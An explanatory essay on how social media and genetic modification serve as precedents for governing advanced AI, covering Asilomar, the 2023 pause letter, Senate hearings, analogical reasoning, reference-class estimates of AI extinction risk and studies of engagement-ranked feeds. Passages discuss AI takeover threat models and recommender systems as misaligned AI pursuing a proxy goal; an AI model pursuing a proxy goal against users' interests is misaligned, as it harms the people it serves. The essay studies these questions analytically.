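# Social media and genetic modification as precedents for governing advanced AI

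## The three technologies and how they came to be compared

People who debate how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from two earlier technologies, social media and genetic modification. Social media is the usual example of regulating too late, because the platforms had become part of daily life before legislators wrote rules for them. Genetic modification is used to argue both for and against caution. Some commentators admire the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s until they could agree on safety measures. Others blame regulators, above all in Europe, for keeping useful crops off the market. In these arguments, the older technology is a precedent, a past case that people use to predict how a new technology will turn out or to justify a way of governing it.

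### Advanced AI

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the more capable systems expected to follow them. General-purpose systems differ from narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train such systems by running a model through a vast number of examples while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes. The most important of these numbers, the weights, set the strength of the connections between the model's processing units and so shape what it produces. Programmers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

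*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards a goal, carry out tasks with many uncertain steps and affect its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents.

### Social media

Social media, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, are online services where users publish material and see what others publish. On most of them, software called a recommender system chooses and ranks what each user sees, doing much of what an editor does at a newspaper. Recommender systems are a form of narrow AI, so comparing social media with advanced AI partly means comparing an older kind of AI with a newer one. The two also overlap because some social media apps now contain chatbots.

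Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. Instagram followed in 2010, and Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, bought it in 2012. Large-scale legal action came much later. In 2023, 29 American states sued Meta, and in 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement that covers 48 states, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The states objected to the product's design as well as to harmful posts. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* lists the features at issue as infinite scrolling, constant notifications, visible "like" counts and personalised recommendations. Meta rejected the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

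### Three strands of genetic modification

Genetic modification means changing an organism's DNA directly instead of through breeding. The category is too broad to be much use as a precedent for AI, because it covers recombinant DNA research, GM crops and heritable genome editing, which raised different worries and came under different authorities.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) begins its history in 1972, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium of the human gut. By then, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, some of which left "sticky ends" that would rejoin. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used this technique to join DNA from unrelated sources and had bacteria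 copy it. The biologist David Baltimore, in keynote slides for the US National Institutes of Health (2022), treats Boyer's talk about that work in the summer of 1973 as the birth of the field.

The biologists worried that a laboratory microbe might pick up a dangerous trait and escape. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on precedents for AI, gives their two main examples: disease-causing bacteria that acquire resistance to antibiotics, and harmless microbes that acquire genes linked to cancer. In 1974 Berg's group published a letter asking for a moratorium. The conference at Asilomar, California, followed in February 1975. The NIH issued guidelines for the researchers it funded in June 1976, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance in February 1977.

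A GM crop is one whose genes scientists have changed by genetic engineering rather than ordinary breeding, often so that the plant tolerates a weedkiller or resists insects. The first genetically engineered whole food, a slow-softening tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994, and American farmers began planting engineered soya, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996. Disputes over GM food spread in the later 1990s, and the European Union rewrote its approval rules in 2001 and 2003. Keeping the organisms in a laboratory could not resolve these worries, because farmers grow the crops in open fields and people eat them. Some objections were not about safety; Blue and Hogan mention commercial, ethical and social ones. Food, farming and environment agencies decide what farmers may plant and what shops may sell.

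Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of a human embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. It became a practical prospect after 2012, when biochemists showed that they could direct CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses, to cut DNA at a chosen site. In 2015 Berg helped to organise a workshop where scientists, bioethicists and legal experts discussed genome editing in humans. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited the genomes of human embryos. The worries about heritable editing concern the health of particular children, descendants who cannot consent, and a return of eugenics. They are handled mainly by medical regulators and under national laws on embryos and fertility treatment.

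People who say genetic modification shows that pauses work can only be referring to laboratory research or embryo editing, while those who say it shows the harm of excessive caution are nearly always referring to crops. Evidence about crops does not apply to laboratory research or embryo editing without further argument, or vice versa.

### Who makes the comparison, and why

AI researchers were borrowing from the genetic precedent by 2009. That February a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, met at Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of AI. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that they had chosen the site partly for its association with the biologists' meeting and scientists' social responsibility, but that "the symbolism stops there". Their contrast,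 which is less apt today, was that the biologists had faced sudden advances and met during a moratorium, whereas AI was progressing gradually, at a pace its researchers found somewhat disappointing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a meeting at the same site in January 2017. According to its account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), participants from universities and industry revised a draft list of principles in small groups and then voted on the different versions. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported. The account does not mention the 1975 conference. Blue and Hogan, who criticise the process, see the same model in both cases: an invitation-only meeting of experts, a set of principles, and a call for a temporary halt. They also point out that the 1970s moratorium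 came before the main conference and gave the scientists time to prepare for it, while the call to halt AI training came six years after the AI principles.

That call was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March that eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. To show that a pause was possible, it cited technologies that society had already paused. A footnote named human cloning, changes to the human germline (the cells that pass DNA to descendants), eugenics and gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities.

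Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave a different example. Asked whether anyone had done this before, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference and credited the resulting rules with "huge progress in biotechnology". The Asilomar example would ask AI companies for something like a short, voluntary halt to some laboratory experiments, whereas the earlier example would ask for something like a lasting refusal to alter human heredity. The six-month pause proposed in the letter was closer to the Asilomar example.

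In Washington, senators compared AI with social media. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified at a Senate hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, said in his opening statement that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before its threats became real. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), also shows that Senator Richard Durbin was less hopeful. The committee had just approved four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue that Durbin said had waited almost two decades for attention, and he reminded colleagues that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reported that Senator Cory Booker criticised Congress's record in similar terms. Senator Josh Hawley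 turned to other precedents, wondering whether AI would resemble the printing press or the atom bomb.

Blumenthal repeated the point through the year. In July, the senator said the earlier mistake had been "to delay and disregard the danger", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. By September, Blumenthal was giving a stronger warning that AI, once released, would be harder to contain than social media, according to the office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

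By 2026, soon after the Meta settlement, child-safety campaigners were making the same argument. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, an October 2026 Associated Press story published in La Nación, quotes several of them. Kristin Bride, who has campaigned for social media reform since her teenage son died, said the settlement dealt with dangers known for years and asked how anyone would address future ones. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics, objected to releasing a product to a population and only afterwards finding out whether it does harm.

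Critics of the rules on GM crops argue that regulators responded more to an unfamiliar method and public alarm than to evidence of harm, and that this hurt farmers and consumers by delaying some crops and blocking others. They fear that hurried AI laws would likewise delay or block useful software.

### Four kinds of claim

These groups make four kinds of claims, and a reader can accept one kind and reject the rest without contradiction.

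A risk claim holds that AI can do harm in the way the older technology did, or on a similar scale. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, calls recommendation algorithms the "nearest empirical precedent" for its subject, arguing that they promoted divisive material because it kept people engaged. The paper also asserts that they radicalised politics and shifted elections within years of deployment, but the two works it cites for this date from 2014, too early to have measured most of the decade in question. Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, made a risk claim about a difference in size when he told the Associated Press that AI is a much bigger threat to children than social media.

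Blumenthal's argument is mainly about timing. He holds that rules work best at a certain point in a technology's life, and that legislators missed that point with social media. Critics of GM rules also object to the timing, but they think the rules came too early and were too strict. One rough measure of pace is how long companies took to introduce their own safeguards. OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers about four years after it launched ChatGPT, whereas Meta introduced them on Instagram in 2024, twelve years after buying it. AI companies have been quicker by that measure, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards protect anyone.

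Tools claims hold that the rules that suited the older technology, or would have suited it, will suit AI. Legislators often act on this assumption without stating it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how analogies with online platforms led regulators to apply data-protection law to automated decisions and to treat AI output as a variant of what users post. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that many chatbot bills mistakenly copy age checks, content restrictions and outright bans that had not worked on social media. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, has a narrower doubt. A two-hour daily limit makes some sense for a social media feed, but Kreps points out that teenagers also use AI for tutoring and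 homework, so the same limit would cut off uses that parents want. Her doubt is compatible with Blumenthal's view that Congress should hurry.

A politics claim predicts that the people involved will behave as they did before: companies will resist or shape the rules, the public will trust or rebel, and legislators will stall. Haidt made one when he said that if campaigners cannot win on social media, the cause will be "hopeless on AI". The genetic precedent supports competing predictions. Blue and Hogan conclude from Asilomar that when experts define the problem first, the public and its regulators are left reacting to them, and they expect the AI principles to have the same effect. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology concludes that technical experts do not keep control of the argument for long. It puts more weight on what happened after Asilomar in Cambridge and other American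 cities, where residents demanded a say. Those in Cambridge won stricter rules than the federal ones.

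## What a historical comparison can and cannot prove

Claims about risk, timing, tools and politics all rest on inferences about AI from what happened to another technology. Such an inference can be called a metaphor, an analogy, a precedent or a reference class. These terms mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably, and one example is enough to show the differences. Suppose a parent worries that chatbots will harm teenagers in the way that critics believe Instagram did.

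Calling the chatbot "an Instagram that talks back" is a metaphor. It evokes a mood and associations without stating which associations apply. An analogy is more definite. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A photo feed and a typed conversation look different, but in both cases a company may earn more the longer a teenager stays, and may adjust its software accordingly. A legislator uses Instagram as a precedent by pointing out that the states sued thirteen years after its launch and concluding that chatbots need rules sooner.

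A reference class is a group of cases. The parent might group Instagram with comic books, television and video games, all of which alarmed earlier parents, and ask what share of them seriously harmed children. That share is the base rate, a starting estimate of the chance that the chatbot will too. Using a class instead of a single precedent can change the conclusion, since Instagram alone may look like a warning while a group that includes comic books may look reassuring.

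### The argument from analogy

In its barest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A has features F and outcome O.
2. B has features F.
3. Therefore B will probably have outcome O.

Here A is social media or a strand of genetic modification, and B is advanced AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives much the same form. The conclusion of such an argument is never certain, and according to the entry, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good ones from bad ones.

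Counting the similarities between two cases does not show whether a conclusion about one applies to the other. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

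The three lines above leave out the most important premise, that F caused O. Suppose social media harmed some teenagers because companies ranked posts by how well they held attention. A chatbot whose maker tunes it to prolong conversations would then share that cause, and the comparison would be a real warning. A coding assistant that businesses pay for by the task would not share it, even if the same company built both products with the same investors' money. If the harm instead came from teenagers comparing themselves with photographs of their friends, the comparison would give little reason to worry about either product. The list of similarities between social media and AI is the same in both cases, even though the cause of the harm differs.

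In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out analogies as tables with one column for each case. The rows show which features match, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected. Hesse required the connections within a column to be causal.

Requiring a known causal link before accepting an analogy as plausible may be slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, and Franklin predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, only that they went together, and the encyclopedia still counts his argument as plausible. But Franklin then called for an experiment to test his prediction. Someone who forecasts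 a catastrophe from advanced AI cannot test the forecast so easily, so more depends on knowing the cause beforehand.

The philosopher Paul Bartha's version has two conditions, which allow for Franklin's case. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the older case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. Looking for the connection also guards against misleading similarities. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate.

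Courts have long reasoned this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the harm was foreseeable and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he could inspect the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is not much like a bottle of ginger beer, but the principle extended to it because the reasons for the first decision still applied.

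To support a particular rule for AI, a historical comparison has to show whether a similar rule succeeded or failed, and that AI shares whatever made it do so. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a guide to such comparisons, gives an example that does not meet this standard: cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, so governments should regulate AI, which may also do more harm than good. That governments regulate cigarettes does not show that the rules worked, or why. Two technologies can pose similar risks and still need different rules, because the conditions that made a rule work for one may be missing for the other.

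### How comparisons steer policy

Comparisons influence policy whether or not they meet these standards. Matthijs Maas reviewed the evidence in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, which collects 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "weapon" and "the new electricity". He describes five stages at which a comparison can have an effect: when engineers decide what to build, when scholars choose what to study, when issues compete for a place on the agenda, when policymakers frame their options, and when legislators and judges fit the technology into law.

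Soviet computing is an example from the earliest stage. In the 1950s, Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" and focused on managing large systems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Genetic modification served as a comparison at a later stage, when early debates about nanotechnology borrowed heavily from the cases of GM organisms and asbestos.

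The legal examples have the most direct consequences, because a court's choice of analogy can determine who is liable for the same software. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law of 1996, protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, its developer may be able to claim some of that protection, but if the court decides that the chatbot creates content, the developer may be liable for its false and damaging statements.

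Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which the choice of metaphor had a real but fairly modest effect on ordinary judgement. Some participants read a description of crime as a "beast", and others read of it as a "virus". Those who read about a beast leaned more towards policing and punishment, while those who read about a virus put more weight on measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups supported law and order, with a smaller majority in the virus group.

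Maas accepts the use of analogies in the debate. In his view, a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. The Institute for Law & AI review recommends asking what each metaphor emphasises, what it hides and which others were available. This approach seems right for metaphors that organise a discussion, but it is too lenient for comparisons used to make predictions, because predictions can be wrong. Maas is more critical of comparisons and definitions that legislators write into statute. For example, American export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" without allowing for growth in computing power, and the rules soon no longer matched their purpose.

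### The case against AI risk analogies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) collects ten comparisons by well-known commentators, who likened AI to nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and a superior alien species, among other things. He argues that such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, yet leave listeners feeling that they understand it.

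Barnett also thinks people choose analogies for their effect. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but may maul its keeper when grown. Barnett asks why Cotra did not pick a golden retriever. The chimpanzee does show that a kind upbringing doesn't guarantee a safe adult, as he accepts. But it cannot show that a dangerous AI is likely, because the golden retriever is an equally available comparison and suggests the opposite.

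Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, and supplying an example in a reference class. He considers the first two poor as arguments, even when they help a listener. He considers the third weak until someone has searched for all the relevant cases, not only those that support a favoured image. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay of January 2026, is an example of what he objects to. It pairs each of thirteen ways a superintelligent AI might go wrong with cases where a similar pattern did serious harm, such as Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and the growth of tumours. This is decent evidence that such patterns occur, but not of how often, because the essay sets out to collect harmful cases and does not count the occasions when a stronger party arrived and no disaster followed.

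David Manheim replied to Barnett that the AI systems in question do not exist yet, so nobody can inspect them. Barnett had described his expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim called this analogy "with extra steps", and worse in one respect, because an open analogy shows the reader what the argument is. Chris Leong, who also replied, thought that most people need something concrete to help them understand. He proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between them, which would address much of the chimpanzee problem.

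The first of two better defences is that analogies suggest hypotheses. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, but it took tests on animals and then on people to prove it. Blumenthal's comparison with social media can likewise give Congress a reason to look for harms early, and an argument for looking needs much less support than a forecast.

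The other defence is that some analogies rest on a shared mechanism. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the moon had mountains, because light and shadow work the same way there as on earth. Some comparisons between recommender systems and chatbots might also rest on a shared mechanism, since developers may adjust both kinds of software to raise a measured score. Nobody has demonstrated such a mechanism for comparisons with chimpanzees and aliens. Barnett's criticism is convincing against those comparisons, but much less so where the mechanism is known.

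### Rival reference classes

Barnett's remedy of gathering all the relevant cases runs into what philosophers call the reference class problem. An event belongs to many groups, and its probability can change depending on which group is used. AI is a feared invention, a consumer product, a military technology and possibly the first thing on earth to exceed human intelligence, and each description calls for comparison with a different set of past cases.

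Some philosophers regard the reference class problem as a flaw only in the theory that identifies probability with frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it also affect the other main theories, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual probability from predicting many at once. Statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem when there are many predictions to make, as for an insurer with a million customers, but Roth and Tolbert conclude that purely statistical tools cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of advanced AI is an individual case, so better statistics will not remove the problem here.

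*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses rival reference classes to estimate priors for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. These priors are starting probabilities that a forecaster would then adjust in light of specific arguments. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and some of his measures are only loose proxies for extinction.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
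|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction, given that none has | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
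| Other suggested causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | Chance of extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |

The average for intelligent species is more than a thousand times the average for asteroids and similar threats. Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got priors between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. A critic might call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. Those who are most worried about AI, for instance, tend to need the comparison with what humans did to other animals. This is useful because it gives people a specific comparison to argue about, though it does not settle the disagreement.

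### A worked example

A simplified calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of the real risk, shows what remains in dispute. Suppose serious people feared that each of ten past technologies would cause a global catastrophe, and none did.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a way to estimate, from a short record, the chance that an outcome will occur in the next case. It treats every possible underlying rate, from never to always, as equally likely before any cases are observed, and then adjusts for what has happened. If the outcome occurred s times in n cases, the estimate for the next case is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no catastrophes in ten cases, that is 1/12, or about 8%.

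The record contains no catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so the figure depends partly on a starting assumption that does not come from history. For his class of threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff used another such assumption, which gives extra weight to rates near zero and near one. With the ten imaginary technologies, his assumption would give about 4.5%.

A larger uncertainty is whether AI belongs with the ten at all. Suppose a forecaster has 60% credence that it does, credence being a degree of belief, and would put the risk at 30% if it does not. The forecaster should weight the two estimates accordingly:

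0.6 × 1/12 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.05 + 0.12 = 17%

Someone who agrees about everything else but has 90% credence that AI belongs in the class gets 0.075 + 0.03, or 10.5%.

Doubling the record from ten harmless technologies to twenty would lower the first forecaster's estimate only from 17% to 14.7%. Even an endless record would not bring it below 12%, because that part comes entirely from the possibility that AI is a different sort of thing. The estimate depends mostly on the 30% and on the forecaster's credence that AI belongs in the same class as these technologies. Counting past technologies doesn't establish either number, so two people who agree on every historical fact can still reach very different estimates.

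The count of ten is also open to challenge. *On AI Doom*, an essay on the common reply that people have always expected new technology to end the world, grants that the reply would be strong if every generation had held such a fear for well-argued reasons. It then asks whether the earlier fears were really about extinction. If people had feared seven of the ten technologies only for lesser reasons, such as lost jobs or declining morals, three relevant cases would remain and Laplace's rule would give 1/5, or 20%. Equally, anyone who argues that AI is different, and so lowers the credence that it belongs in the same class as these technologies, should give a specific reason, since sceptics complain that nobody could refute the bare assertion.

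### The cases nobody could record

The historical record is also flawed as evidence about the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to study it will find that humanity survived, however great the danger was.

If a thousand worlds each developed ten dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 20% chance of killing everyone, about 107 worlds would survive. Historians in those worlds would have a record of ten dangerous technologies and no extinction. Using Laplace's rule, they would estimate the risk from the next technology at 8%, less than half its true value. If the chance were 1% per technology, about 904 worlds would survive, and their historians would have the same record. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their survival as evidence of low risk. Some think they can, because survival is more common when risk is low, while others object that survivors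 could not have observed anything else.

Survivorship bias affects this comparison only by hiding outcomes that would have left no one to observe them. A disaster that killed millions would still appear in the record, as would many near misses. The bias also matters little for most of what people want to learn from social media and genetic modification, such as harm to teenagers, a delayed crop or a broken moratorium, because people survive to report these events. It becomes a problem when someone argues that because those technologies did not end humanity, AI will not either.

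### Three questions for a precedent

A reader can test any comparison between AI and an older technology by asking three things:

1. Which feature do the two technologies share?
2. Did that feature cause the outcome in the older case?
3. Does advanced AI have the feature, in a form that could work in the same way?

For example, someone might claim that AI companies could keep to a voluntary pause because biologists did so in the 1970s. "Both were powerful new technologies" doesn't answer the first question, because it has no bearing on pausing. A better answer might be that a small group of researchers could observe one another's work. Answering the second question then requires historical evidence that the biologists complied for that reason, and not because the halt was short or because they feared for their funding. Answering the third requires evidence about how many companies can train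 advanced AI today and how much each can see of what the others are doing. The argument needs both answers, which draw on separate expertise in the history of Asilomar and in AI engineering.

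## Social media feeds as systems that pursued the wrong goal

Some critics of social media consider it the first large case of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues a goal other than the one people wanted it to serve. If they are right, social media and advanced AI share a cause of harm, which would make this comparison stronger than most.

### The "first contact" argument

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, popularised the argument in 2023. They had already reached a large audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media. Harris said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that their move into AI began in January 2023, when people inside AI laboratories called them both. They soon gave a talk on the subject, before GPT-4 launched, according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

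*Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (2023), a blog post, describes social media as humanity's "first contact with AI" and says that the seemingly harmless aim of maximising engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, had huge unintended consequences. The second contact is with AI that creates material instead of selecting it. In an interview quoted in *The death of consensus reality*, Raskin calls the older kind "curation AI", because it chooses which posts, videos and sounds reach people. According to The Singju Post, Harris told the interviewer Steven Bartlett that the AI behind social media was "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue".

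Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had made a similar case in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes a passage in which Russell concedes that the algorithms behind feeds "aren't particularly intelligent", but points out that they directly influence billions of people. The concession helps his argument, because if simple software with the wrong goal can do serious damage, more capable software with the wrong goal might do more.

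### How a feed is ranked

Platforms differ in the details and change them often, but the usual method has four steps:

1. Software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere.
2. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to click, reply and so on, and how long the user will watch.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
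4. It sorts the posts by their totals. Whatever the user does next becomes data for training later predictions.

In April 2023, the ranking system at Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

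The total stands in for how much the user values the post, which the company cannot observe. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a hidden but serious fault in much of the software that learns from human behaviour. The software predicts people's clicks, though its designers hope to identify people's preferences.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose a platform gives a click a weight of 1, a reply 10 and each minute of viewing 0.5. It has three posts to rank for one user.

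| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score | User's own order, on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the other party's voters | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.50 | Third |
| Friend's news about a new job | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.85 | First |
| Guide to local school admissions | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.60 | Second |

The insult scores 0.30 + (10 × 0.08) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.50 and ranks first, though the user would have put it last. This can happen even if all the predictions are accurate. Adjusting the weights wouldn't help, because the insult has the highest figure in every column of predictions and so ranks first under any positive weights.

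The company would need a different signal. It could ask some users whether they want to see such posts, train a model to predict the answer on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), and add that prediction to the score. If the model predicted −0.6 for the insult, 0.8 for the friend's news and 0.5 for the school guide, the totals would become 0.90, 1.65 and 1.10, which would rank the posts in the user's own order. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already do a little of this. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so engagement still dominates.

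### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured how far a real feed differed from what its users wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The researchers reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings usually vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and users felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75.

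The results on what users wanted only partly fit the "wrong goal" argument. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement seems to have been a tolerable measure of what users wanted for most tweets, but a bad one for political tweets.

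The team then rebuilt each feed from the tweets the user had said they wanted. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The team had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each feed, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, if the aim is a healthier public debate, what users want on reflection is also an imperfect proxy for it.

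### Whether feeds changed people's politics

The audit recorded reactions to individual tweets at a single time, and those reactions may not last. Several experiments have looked for longer-lasting political effects. Many measure affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing party, by asking people to rate the parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that critics had suggested such feeds as a remedy for polarisation. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and more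 untrustworthy material on both platforms, though less uncivil material on Facebook. Their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months. A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut 23,377 Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

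These null results have limits. The experiments could not reliably detect an average change in affective polarisation much smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, so even users whose feeds the experiments left alone did not see the usual ranking.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found an effect that the Meta design would have missed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, so some participants had ranking switched on and others had it switched off.

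Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching ranking off had no comparable effect, and neither change altered affective polarisation.

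The likely explanation is that users newly exposed to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Turning off the ranking would leave much of its influence in place, which may be why the Meta experiment found no effect. This explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

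Other researchers changed the ranking instead of switching it off. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The software moved posts with at least four of these features lower in some users' feeds and added such posts to other users' feeds.

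In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that users who saw fewer of these posts became 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than users whose feeds stayed the same, while those who saw more became 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The first has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.15 to 4.06.

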